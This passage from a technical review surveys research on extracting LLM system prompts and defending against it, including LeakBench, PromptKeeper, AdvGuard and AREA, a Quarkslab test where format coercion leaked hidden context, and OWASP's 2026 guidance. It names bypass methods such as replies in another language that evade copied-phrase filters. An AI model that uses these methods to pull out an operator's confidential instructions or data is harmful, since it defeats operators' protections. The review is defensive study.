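In conversations where Zheng and colleagues knew the prompt, the consistency score correlated closely with similarity to the true text (r = 0.94). This supports using agreement to judge an extraction when there is a prompt to find, but it doesn't show how the score behaves when there is no prompt.

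### Verbatim leaks and leaks of substance

Whether an extraction counts as a success depends heavily on whether the attacker needs the exact words. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) counted only near-verbatim copies, with a similarity of at least 0.9. Their attacks recovered 29% to 80% of unprotected prompts from GPT-4.1, depending on the attack and the set of prompts. When they added a plain instruction not to disclose the prompt, the rate fell to 0%.

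In *Just Ask*, a similar instruction reduced average similarity by only 6%. The two findings are compatible, because an instruction may stop a model from reciting its prompt but do little to stop it from describing the contents. Das and colleagues also used fixed attacks, while Zheng and colleagues' system adapted its attacks to the model's answers. If the two similarity scales are comparable, the average extraction from Zheng and colleagues' four frontier models would have counted as a failed extraction under Das and colleagues' criterion, even when the prompts had no protection.

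For the kitchen shop, the substance of the system prompt may matter more than its wording. Suppose a customer asks how the assistant usually handles complaints, and it answers that it tends to suggest store credit before a refund. That answer discloses the one instruction the shop wanted to hide, but it may share no phrases with the system prompt, so a filter that looks for copied sentences would let it through.

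Similarity scores are a poor guide to whether a prompt's substance has leaked, because they can miss a detail that changes a rule's meaning. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming meetings. A version telling the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84 out of 100 on a measure of shared word sequences, while a faithful paraphrase scored 27. A measure designed to capture meaning also rated the reversed version higher, at 97 to 87. Zheng and colleagues used a different measure, but it might also give a near-perfect score to a recovered prompt that put the shop's refund limit at $500 instead of $50.

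Li and colleagues also tested an older attack on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and found that the quality of the recovered text declined as complexity rose. Their chatbot tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the size of the decline may differ on current models. Still, recovering the gist of a short persona is much easier than recovering every rule in a long commercial prompt.

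### Why extraction can work when other overrides fail

A model that reliably enforces the $50 refund limit may still disclose it. A customer can get an $80 refund only if the assistant does something its instructions forbid, but the limit itself is information that the assistant has to read, and often use, to do its job.

Answering an ordinary question often requires a model to reveal part of its prompt. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without supplying a system prompt, and it answered correctly (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). A model has no clock, so Willison inferred that OpenAI was adding the date in a hidden prompt. GPT-5 strongly resisted revealing the rest of that prompt, but withholding the date would have made it less useful without protecting anything important.

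Rules on what to disclose are therefore harder to specify than a refund limit. The short programs that grade IH-Challenge can detect a PIN in a reply, but not whether the reply reveals the substance of a store-credit policy. If the scoring is too strict, the model learns to refuse customers who ask how refunds work. If it is too lenient, replies that paraphrase the confidential policy pass.

Partial success is also more useful in extraction, because someone who learns half of the shop's rules keeps that half, while a customer who almost persuades the assistant to pay $80 gets nothing. OpenAI's direct injection scores come from single-message attacks, so an operator can't infer from them how much a model would disclose over a long and mostly ordinary conversation.

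### Is secrecy "not achievable"?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". The lay summary of *Just Ask* on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference, is more cautious, saying that secrecy "might not be achievable" and that the system recovered the instructions "nearly every time".

The cautious version fits the evidence better. The study gives little support to either version for exact wording, since only one of the 41 models produced verbatim text and its developer had already published the prompt. The evidence is stronger for substance, since extractions from Claude Code and Gemini CLI captured most of a real prompt's meaning. Such leaks are also reasonable to expect, because an assistant can't answer questions about its work without drawing on its instructions. But a few successes on prompts that nobody was guarding closely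 don't prove that every prompt will leak.

"Current technology" is also too broad, because Zheng and colleagues tested only defenses written into the prompt itself. They acknowledge that stronger defenses exist but would need changes by the model's provider. Their advice to treat system prompts as effectively public doesn't depend on the broader claim, because an operator who can't rule out a leak should plan for one.

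The conclusion is also nearly a year old, because Zheng and colleagues call their extractions a snapshot from January 2026. The June revision includes a smaller test on six models with known prompts. Two of them, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, are newer versions of models from the original 41, and their average similarity scores were 0.75 and 0.68. The study did not cover GPT-5.6, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and OpenAI has since made large gains against direct injection, so the January results aren't evidence of how easily these models disclose a prompt.

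Evidence on the newer Claude models comes from public leaks rather than controlled tests. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within about a day the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as its full system prompt, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. He did the same for Fable 5.1 within hours of its release on September 1. Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak* reports that this second text is more than 270,000 characters long.

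If the texts are genuine, determined attackers could still extract very long prompts in the second half of 2026. The posts don't show how many attempts failed or whether the model was told to keep the text confidential. Readers can check part of the Fable 5.1 text against a version of the prompt that Anthropic publishes for its consumer apps (Willison, 2026). That version contains only the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off, so a match would not verify the rest.

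## LeakBench: prompt leakage in real applications and the defences against it

*Just Ask* questioned models directly, and many of them may have had no system prompt to reveal. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests on 1,200 finished applications, which do have system prompts. It also introduces LeakBench, a benchmark for comparing defenses.

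### How often real applications leaked

Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications from each of six platforms where developers can publish assistants: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications with different levels of popularity and types of use, and sent each one extraction requests from public collections, repeating every request ten times.

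A leak counted if the developer confirmed it. If the developer couldn't be reached, the same request had to produce consistent content at least seven times out of ten, and two researchers had to agree that it was the prompt. By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across the six platforms, which the study does not identify individually.

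Some of these leaks may be partly invented, because consistency is weaker evidence than confirmation. On the other hand, anyone could have copied these attacks from the internet, and a more skilled attacker might have done better.

Every leaked prompt contained the application's main task and rules, which is enough for a competitor to imitate the application. A few exposed more, including internal documents, workflow details and developers' home addresses. Access secrets such as API keys appeared in 1.6% of the leaking applications, or about 17. One popular travel planner's prompt contained a working key to a map service, which the developer canceled after hearing from the researchers. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that users could obtain the prompt.

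About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 550, had an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Only 136 applications in the sample did not leak. Even if all 136 had that instruction, about 80% of the applications with the instruction still leaked.

### How LeakBench scores a defense

LeakBench contains 50 system prompts from public collections, not from the 1,200 applications, so they may be simpler than what a company would write. For each model, Yang and colleagues assembled 200 extraction requests from online communities, earlier papers and automated searches. They also wrote about 100 ordinary requests for each prompt to test whether a defense interferes with the application's normal work.

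GPT-4.1 gave each reply two scores from 1 to 10, one for how much of the prompt it revealed and one for how useful it was. The main tests used three small open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The results for Llama 3.1 were as follows.

| Defense | Kind | Prompt revealed (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the length of quotations | Added text | 7.09 | 7.59 |
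| Decoy prompt | Added text | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| Random words around the prompt | Added text | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Repeated filler before the prompt | Added text | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| PromptKeeper | Check on the output | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Learned substitute | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Learned substitute | 1.11 | 4.36 |

The defences that only add text kept the assistant useful but let much of the prompt leak, while the learned substitutes protected the prompt better but made the assistant less useful. Yang and colleagues give no comparable score for an unprotected prompt, so it isn't clear whether the added text helped a little or not at all.

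### Instructions not to disclose the prompt

The simplest defense is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to keep the prompt private. Any operator can add one, and it causes almost no delay. On Llama 3.1, such an instruction scored 7.64 for usefulness but 6.14 for leakage.

To find out why these instructions fail, Yang and colleagues measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. For each attack they calculated

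A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention on the tokens of the non-disclosure instruction and A_adv is the average on the attacker's message. The ratio tended to be lower when attacks succeeded, starting with the first token of the reply. This fits Gupta and Tembey's finding that shifts in attention help identify successful injections. It doesn't establish the cause, because a model that is already going to comply might put more weight on the request for that reason.

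Yang and colleagues also argue that the model's arithmetic magnifies a small advantage for the attacker. Attention weights depend exponentially on raw scores, most of which are negative and hardly count. For two texts of equal length, they estimate the ratio of attention on the attack to attention on the instruction as

e^(μ_A − μ_D) × ρ_A / ρ_D

where μ is the average of the non-negative scores in each text and ρ is the share of tokens that have one. Their measurements give a ratio of only about 1.2 for the two Llama models and 1.6 for Mistral. Averages this close can't explain why the attacker's text would dominate, although a few tokens with very high scores might.

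Better wording can make an instruction much more effective. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, used a language model to search for it. In each round, the model proposes five protective passages to append to the system prompt. A program tests each passage against 50 extraction requests and a set of ordinary questions, and the model uses the best results so far to write five more. The search tries to

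minimize L(P ⊕ S) subject to U(P ⊕ S) ≥ τ

where P is the operator's prompt, S is the added passage and ⊕ joins them. L measures leakage, with most weight on the worst cases, U measures usefulness, and τ is the lowest acceptable usefulness.

Jawad and Brunel then tested the passages on 30 application-style prompts, with 59 extraction requests not used in the search. The table gives the share of attempts in which a judge model detected a paraphrase of the prompt in the reply.

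| Protection | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Plain instruction | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Filter for copied phrases | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| The same filter, reply in another language | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| Optimized passage | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Optimized passage, reply in another language | 9% | 6% | 3% |

Jawad and Brunel tested more recent models than LeakBench did, and their findings support the distinction between wording and substance in the *Just Ask* results. Across all their tests, an unprotected GPT-5-mini gave a near-verbatim copy of its system prompt in at most 4% of attempts but a paraphrase in 22% to 54%.

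The optimized passage is a clear improvement and needs only ordinary API access. But the 8% leak rate is an average over 59 different requests, so the average protected prompt still leaked in response to about five of them. An attacker who tried all 59 would often succeed unless the leaks were concentrated in a few prompts.

The protective passage appears to make replies only slightly less useful, but the measure is crude. It compares the meaning of replies with that of reference answers from GPT-4o. On one set of prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored almost 15% higher with the passage than without it, and a passage about secrecy is unlikely to have improved the answers that much.

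How much careful wording helps also depends on the model. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) used 46 system prompts that models refused to disclose when asked directly. Many of these models disclosed them when the request looked like a formatting task. The researchers then had a reasoning model rewrite the confidentiality rules to be more explicit and to take priority over other requests. For one common format, leakage fell from 63% to 7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 91% to 41% on GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 87% to 61% on Llama 3 8B.

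An operator therefore learns very little from asking the assistant for its prompt and getting a refusal. Sahu and colleagues did not measure whether the stricter rules made the models less helpful. One of their rewritten prompts forbids the model even to acknowledge that a secret exists, and a rule like that could make the kitchen shop's assistant evasive about refunds.

### Checks on the reply

An output check inspects the model's finished reply for leaks. The filter in the table above blocks any reply that contains five consecutive words from the prompt. It worked well on GPT-4.1-mini until the attacker asked for a reply in another language, which raised leakage from 3% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues had already concluded in 2023 that such filters could not keep prompts secret in general.

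Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, look for statistical signs of the prompt instead of copied phrases. Their test starts from how probable the model finds its own reply, given the system prompt p and the user's message q. For a reply with tokens r₁ to rₙ, they take the average

M = (1/n) Σ log P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Before launch, the operator calculates M for two sets of sample replies, one generated with the prompt and one without it, and fits a bell curve to each set. For each new reply, PromptKeeper calculates M and divides the height of the "with prompt" curve at that value by the height of the other curve. If the ratio is high, PromptKeeper treats the reply as a leak.

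This is a hypothesis test that starts by assuming the reply leaks. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as 5%, for the share of leaking replies that the test may pass. A higher tolerance lets the assistant follow its prompt more closely but protects the prompt less.

When the test finds a leak, the model answers again from a dummy prompt, which resembles the real one but contains only general instructions. On Llama, this reduced the word overlap between extracted text and the real prompt from 56.3 to 13.2 on a 100-point scale. The overlap was 12.6 when the model had no system prompt, so the attack recovered almost nothing.

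Similarity of meaning fell from 91.0 to 73.1, compared with 73.2 when the model had no prompt. An attack can therefore score 73 for "recovering" a prompt that the model never received. The *Just Ask* scores have no such baseline.

PromptKeeper did less well in LeakBench. On Llama 2 and Mistral it kept leakage scores to about 2.5, but usefulness fell to 3.99 and 4.45, and on Llama 3.1 it stopped few leaks. Yang and colleagues ran it with default settings, which may explain part of the difference. They attribute the drop in usefulness to false alarms, which are more common because the ordinary replies in their benchmark are varied.

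The idea behind PromptKeeper also has a difficulty, because it looks for signs that the prompt influenced the reply, and a useful reply should show that influence. For example, when the shop's assistant correctly explains that staff must approve an $80 refund, its answer depends on the refund rule. If PromptKeeper replaced that answer with one written from a dummy prompt, the new answer might ignore the $50 limit.

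The check takes little time, and PromptKeeper can run it while a reply is streaming to the user. But it needs the probability of every token, which many commercial APIs don't provide. It also needs new reference curves whenever the prompt changes, which is awkward if the application builds a different prompt for each customer.

### What a refusal can reveal

Jiang and colleagues use a dummy prompt instead of a refusal such as "I can't answer that" because a visible refusal can confirm an attacker's guess. If a filter blocks replies only when they match the hidden prompt, the user can infer from each block that something in the reply was right.

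One test used an email assistant whose prompt limited drafts to 100 words. When the assistant was protected by a version of PromptKeeper that returned nothing on detecting a leak, it repeated wrong guesses about the limit but went silent when a guess was close, so an observer could work out the limit even though the assistant never disclosed it. With the dummy prompt, the assistant responded in the same way to right and wrong guesses.

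The same problem could affect the kitchen shop. If a filter blocked any reply that mentioned a $50 refund limit but allowed replies that mentioned $40 or $60, it would reveal the figure it was meant to protect.

*Proxy Barrier* (2025) puts a second model in front of the assistant and asks it only to repeat the user's message. If the second model does anything else, the message probably contains an instruction that can take over a model, and the system blocks it. The reported effectiveness is up to 98.8%. The second model never sees the system prompt, so a block reveals less than a refusal from the assistant would. An attacker can learn about the detector from the block, but can't confirm what the system prompt contains.

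In October, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGuard, which also examines only the user's messages. One classifier judges each message separately. A second stage links messages with similar meanings to detect repeated rewording across a session. AdvGuard adds about 33 milliseconds per message, and it caught between 91% and 100% of extraction requests mixed into ordinary traffic.

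AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of ordinary messages, although the rate was below 1% in most of the mixed-traffic tests, where one message in ten was an attack. If the shop received one extraction attempt per thousand messages, a 3.4% error rate would produce about 34 false alarms for each real attempt. Some of those false alarms could end a customer's conversation, because AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session once its second stage finds an attack.

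The second stage also starts only after 30 related messages. *Just Ask* allowed at most 20 attempts per model and usually needed one, so only the single-message classifier could have stopped it. Requests for the prompt are hard to detect because they can look harmless. When Yang and colleagues tried an existing prompt injection detector on LeakBench, it caught only 38.3% of the extraction requests.

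### Replacing the readable prompt

PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written prompt with learned numbers meant to produce the same behavior, so the model never receives the prompt's text and can't recite it.

A model normally converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. PromptObfuscation starts with vectors that don't correspond to any words. It adjusts them until the model's replies to a set of sample questions are similar to the replies it gives with the real prompt. The application then uses the vectors in place of the prompt. SysVec works in a similar way but inserts its numbers into the model's middle layers.

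ProxyPrompt also replaces the system prompt with a substitute. Jawad and Brunel describe it as a learned proxy that works for ordinary requests but is meaningless to anyone who extracts it. In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2025) report that it protected the prompt in 94.70% of 264 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 42.80% for the next-best defense. LeakBench did not include ProxyPrompt, so these figures can't be compared with the scores for the other substitutes.

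A substitute learns from a limited set of examples, so if no sample question involves a refund above $50, the numbers may not preserve the rule for that case. Yang and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they built three working agents on Qwen3-30B. PromptObfuscation preserved the behavior of an agent with a simple persona but substantially degraded one with many rules.

They also offer a mathematical reason why substitutes are harder to train. If a substitute has k vectors of d numbers each, and must be able to represent every prompt in a set S, then

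kd ≥ log|S| / log(2R/η)

where each number lies between −R and R, and η is the smallest difference that matters. This limit is easy to satisfy. Suppose S contains every possible prompt of 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, and each number can take 1,000 distinguishable values. The right-hand side is then about 6,800, so two vectors of 4,096 numbers would be enough. The substitutes evidently have room for the rules, and the harder problem is learning them from examples.

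Even a perfect substitute would hide only the text, so customers could still infer the $50 limit from the assistant's behavior.

Yang and colleagues' defense, AREA, keeps the written prompt and adds eight learned vectors after a non-disclosure instruction. Training adjusts the vectors to increase attention on the instruction, produce a set refusal when someone tries to extract the prompt, and leave ordinary replies unchanged. On Llama 3.1, AREA scored 1.40 for leakage and 7.13 for usefulness, a much better combination than any of the seven earlier defenses achieved. Because AREA also trains the refusal directly, this result only partly supports the theory about attention.

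All these methods need more control over the model than a text-only API offers, so they suit companies that host their own models. They also need separate training for each prompt, which an operator would have to repeat after editing the prompt. On one high-end NVIDIA processor, training took about 9 minutes for AREA and between 12 and 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation and SysVec.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

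Most of these results come from attackers who did not respond to the defense they faced, and many come from small models.

| Defense | Models in the main tests | Did attackers adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized passage (Jawad and Brunel) | GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | No |
| Rewritten rules (Sahu and colleagues) | Seven, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B | No |
| PromptKeeper | Llama and Mistral models with 7–8 billion parameters | Only in the word-limit demonstration |
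| AdvGuard | GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 | Yes, to the system's responses |
| AREA | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Yes, with knowledge of the defense |

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against two automated attacks that adapt to the target's responses. The attacks recovered an exact copy of the prompt at most 1% of the time and a copy embedded in longer text at most 9% of the time. Neither measure counts paraphrases. Nayan and colleagues also assumed that each attacker stayed within one session, but a real attacker could open several accounts.

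Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against requests designed to exploit its method. These had little success, with leakage scores of 1.00 to 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 for an unprotected prompt. An attacker that kept revising its requests after reading the replies made slow and uneven progress.

In the hardest test, the researchers helped the attacker by comparing the replies with the true prompt and keeping the requests that produced the closest matches. After 90 rounds, the replies were mostly paraphrases of the prompt, with a similarity of meaning of about 0.67. That is roughly the level reached by the fixed attacks when the defence was a plain instruction. A real attacker would not have this help, so the result is a worst case. Yang and colleagues recovered some of the protection by retraining AREA with less emphasis on preserving ordinary replies.

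## OWASP's change from system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

The defenses in LeakBench are meant to keep the system prompt from leaking. OWASP advises operators to assume that it will leak, and to build the application so that a leak does little harm. In August 2026, OWASP extended this advice to the rest of the hidden context.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes free security guidance. Its lists aren't binding, but developers and security teams use them to decide what to fix first. One of these lists, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks security risks in software built on language models. Hundreds of security experts contributed to its third edition (OWASP, 2026).

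### What the 2025 entry advised

System prompt leakage was seventh on OWASP's 2025 list, as LLM07. OWASP warned operators not to rely on the prompt's secrecy and described kinds of content that can make a leak harmful. A prompt might name the type of database behind a tool, so an attacker would know what sort of database attack to try. It might also list what the model must refuse, or describe user roles, such as an administrator who can edit any record.

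OWASP also advised having an independent system inspect the model's output, and having ordinary code, whose decisions people can predict and audit, handle permissions. If an application's tasks need different levels of access, it recommended a separate agent for each level, with only the privileges that agent needs. In the kitchen shop, the agent that answers questions about deliveries would then be unable to issue refunds.

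The entry is not entirely consistent, because it also describes an application's internal rules as information that should be kept confidential. An operator can follow both positions by keeping its rules private without depending on their secrecy. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids running code, then uses an injection to get past the ban and run code on the operator's system. Reading the prompt may have helped the attacker, but the operator's serious mistake was letting the model run code with only a written instruction to prevent misuse.

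### A leak that left the system prompt intact

The security company Quarkslab found a leak that the title of the 2025 entry doesn't cover. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes the company's test of a customer's support assistant in a pre-production environment. The assistant's router passed questions to several agents, which could call tools and search internal documents. A guardrail in the system prompt was supposed to keep the assistant from talking about itself.

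Quarkslab made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant for information about itself in a dozen ways, and all failed. The testers then switched to format coercion, a class of attack that concerns the form of the reply instead of its subject. The first such attempt failed, but the second produced a leak.

| Part of the hidden context | Did it come out? | What an attacker could learn |
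|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | – |
| Router and agents | Yes | How the application divides up its work |
| Tool calls and their arguments | Yes | What the tools are called and what inputs they take |
| Retrieved documents and their metadata | Yes | Internal procedures written for support staff |
| Safety classifier's output | Yes | How the application had judged a message |

The early failures would have been weak evidence of the assistant's security, because the attempts were variations on one idea. A tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have concluded that the assistant resisted attack.

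Quarkslab doesn't know which model the customer used. To protect the customer's identity, El Yadini demonstrates the leaks on a mock assistant for an invented health insurer. The assistant runs on GPT-4.1 mini and has five agents, four tools and four fictional procedures. El Yadini points out that the demonstration shows how such leaks happen but not how often. Newer models might resist them better.

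El Yadini explains that a guardrail in the system prompt checks the user's question but not the model's answer. The assistant refused questions that were obviously about itself, but nothing checked whether its other replies contained internal data. In the mock application, the server passes the model's output to the user unchanged. El Yadini therefore doesn't blame LangChain, the open-source framework that connected the assistant's components, and recommends filtering the output as the only reliable fix.

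Output filtering works well for the tool calls and classifier results in this leak, because their recognizable structure lets ordinary code block them without interpreting the reply. It is less reliable for the staff procedures, which the assistant could paraphrase. Jawad and Brunel's filter for copied phrases had a similar weakness with replies in another language.

The word "only" is therefore too strong. The customer could also stop the assistant from retrieving staff procedures when it talks to a member of the public, and a document that never enters the model's input can't appear in its output. A tool that looks up an insurance claim could return only the details the claimant is allowed to see. The filter would then be a second safeguard for any confidential material that still reached the model.

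### What the 2026 entry covers

The title of the 2025 entry, "System Prompt Leakage", does not describe what happened to Quarkslab's customer, whose system prompt stayed hidden. The 2026 list replaces that entry with LLM08, "Hidden Context Exposure". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the new edition, explains that the new entry covers everything in the hidden context, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. Most of what Quarkslab obtained falls within this definition.

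SecureFlag, a security training company, says in its reference page *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* that exposure includes inferring or reconstructing the context as well as extracting its text. A customer who works out the shop's refund limit by trying different amounts has therefore exposed part of the hidden context. This is a security problem only if the information materially increases what an attacker can do.

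The severity ranges from informational to critical. If the shop's prompt contained only advice on tone and a refund rule that also appeared on its website, a leak would be informational. A leaked warehouse password could be critical. SecureFlag gives an example between these extremes, in which an attacker obtains descriptions of an application's tools. The attacker then knows which tools to target, even though no password leaked and the model broke no rule.

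In another of SecureFlag's examples, a support chatbot's prompt contains the code for a premium customer tier, and someone who extracts the code poses as a premium customer. This works only if the application accepts a customer's own claim about their tier. Reading the tier from the logged-in account fixes the problem, because knowing the code no longer helps.

Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure more as something that worsens other risks than as a risk of its own. This is sensible, but it makes the category hard to rank because one leak can fall under two entries. A password leaked from the hidden context, for example, also counts as sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list.

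OWASP's main advice is to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". SecureFlag also recommends giving the model only the tools each task needs, keeping notes about permissions out of the tool descriptions, logging extraction attempts and limiting how quickly a user can send requests. A rate limit would have done little against *Just Ask*, which usually needed a single request. It might have slowed Quarkslab, which needed 131 attempts for its first leak and later used a script to collect the knowledge base's contents one subject at a time.

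### How OWASP combined a vote with 7,714 incidents

OWASP based its earlier rankings only on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to the security company ReversingLabs, 6,639 of these records (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

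In the OWASP (2026) announcement, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, describes this as testing the community's expertise against real incidents. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data would not override it. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it means the list still mostly reflects what practitioners fear.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach public databases.

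That may be right, but the incident count can't confirm it. A low count could also mean that successful injections are rare, or that victims seldom report them. If a customer talked a shop's assistant into an $80 refund, the shop would probably record a small loss and never file a vulnerability report. If OWASP would have treated a high count as evidence of danger, it needs an independent measure of defensive effort before it can treat a low count as evidence of danger too.

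The final order also depends on how OWASP turned votes and incidents into scores. Suppose it had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident data, would have scored

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both, as Invicti's account suggests, its average rank would have been 2, which would have put it first overall. OWASP must therefore have done more than average the ranks, perhaps by also counting the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote.

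Hidden context exposure fell from seventh place to eighth. Misinformation and unbounded consumption (the risk of runaway computing costs) overtook it, while improper output handling dropped below it. The fall is weak evidence that leaks have become less dangerous, since an entry can drop simply because others seem more urgent.

### Sorting the shop assistant's contents

In its 2026 edition, OWASP more broadly recommends making sure that a fooled model can't break anything important, rather than trying to build a model that nobody can fool. For the kitchen shop, this means deciding where to keep each piece of information and where to make each decision.

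| Content | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Tone of voice and how to explain a delay | System prompt |
| Wording of the $50 refund rule | System prompt, with the limit enforced in code |
| Preference for store credit | System prompt, if the shop can accept disclosure |
| Warehouse password | A secrets store that the stock-checking software can read |
| Orders and addresses | A database that checks which customer is logged in |
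| Staff procedures for suspected fraud | Document storage open only to staff accounts |
| Refund approval and customer tier | Application code |

The refund rule belongs in both the assistant's context and the payment software, because the assistant needs the wording to explain the policy and the software needs the number to enforce it. This is consistent with OWASP's advice, as SC Media summarizes it, that hidden context should not be the *sole* control for authorization or policy enforcement.

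When the customer with the $80 kettle asks for a refund, the assistant can send the order number and the amount to a refund tool. The tool's code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, adds up any earlier refunds on it and compares the total with the $50 limit. Because $80 is over the limit, the code rejects the request unless a staff member has approved it, and the assistant tells the customer that staff will review the claim. Although an injection might change the assistant's request, it can't change the result of the check.

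To write this code, the shop also has to decide whether the limit applies to each item or to the whole order. Its prompt left this open, so a model might answer differently from one conversation to the next.

The warehouse password is easier to deal with because the assistant never needs to see it. The stock-checking software can use it and return only the number of kettles available. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs that any credential an agent holds should give access only to what the agent strictly needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. For the shop, that could mean a credential that lets the refund tool issue small refunds but not change a customer's bank details.

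The store-credit instruction is harder to protect. Moving it to secure storage wouldn't help, because the assistant has to receive it to follow it. Customers could also infer it from a few conversations. The shop could accept that people will find out, or it could show store credit as the first option on its refund page, which would achieve much the same thing without a hidden instruction.

Some behavior will still depend on the model. Code can cap a payment, but it can't easily stop the assistant from being rude, giving bad advice about a faulty kettle or promising money that the shop won't pay. Training the model to resist injection and checking its output are still useful for these problems.

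Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with OWASP's recommendation in principle but worries that companies will respond by adding too many approval steps around agents. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates it anew each time. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. That approach suits problems such as rudeness or over-refusal, where one mistake does little harm. It suits refunds less well, because the money may be gone before anyone notices. A refund cap also doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behavior, because it limits only the payment.

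### Whether vendors treat extraction as a vulnerability

Google and Microsoft run bug bounty programs, which pay outside researchers to report security flaws. Under their published rules, the importance of prompt extraction depends on what the prompt contains.

In criteria for its AI products, Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt extraction "only when sensitive information is present in the extracted preamble", meaning the system prompt. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same condition. If the shop's assistant came under these rules, a report revealing the warehouse password would qualify, but one revealing only the assistant's instructions on tone would not.

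Microsoft (2023) lists prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, but bases its severity on how confidential the prompt is. It also requires that the attacker can recover the information with enough confidence or accuracy. That would exclude some extractions in *Just Ask*, because an attacker could not have distinguished a real prompt from an invented one.

For model theft, Microsoft rates the loss of confidential material as critical, of general material as important and of public material as low. Its bounty rules for Copilot, the company's AI assistant, required a severity of critical or important. If Microsoft grades prompts on a similar scale, someone who extracted an already public prompt would have found a vulnerability but earned no bounty. Microsoft's category also covers other inputs to the model, including those of other users, so it is closer to OWASP's 2026 entry than Google's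 rule on the preamble is.

0DIN, a bounty program for flaws in AI models, accepts reports of prompt extraction but rates them as low severity. It reasons that system prompts are not always confidential, though it acknowledges that some developers consider them proprietary and some companies want to protect a competitive advantage or sensitive settings. The low rating is therefore compatible with the view that copying a prompt can harm its owner.

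Bounty programs have struggled to fit AI flaws into their existing rules. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that these flaws often exploit probabilistic systems, which makes the flaws harder to classify, report and fix. An extraction that works once in 131 attempts is harder to reproduce than a conventional software bug, and the vendor may have no single line of code to correct.

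Google has also changed its rules since 2023, when it accepted reports of injections that altered a victim's account without the victim noticing. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the dedicated AI program Google announced in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Such exclusions give researchers less reason to document injections, which may partly explain why so few appear in OWASP's incident data.

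## How much a known system prompt helps an attacker

OWASP treats exposed context as a security problem if it materially increases what an attacker can do. Li and colleagues, who tested extraction on complex prompts, also propose a way to measure that increase. They run a later attack with and without the extracted prompt and subtract one success rate from the other:

adversarial utility = ASR with the extracted prompt − ASR without it

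Suppose that customers who haven't seen the kitchen shop's prompt get its assistant to promise too large a refund in 5% of attempts, while customers who have seen it succeed in 12%. The prompt's adversarial utility is the difference between these two attack success rates (ASRs), which is 7 percentage points.

### Results on GPT-4o

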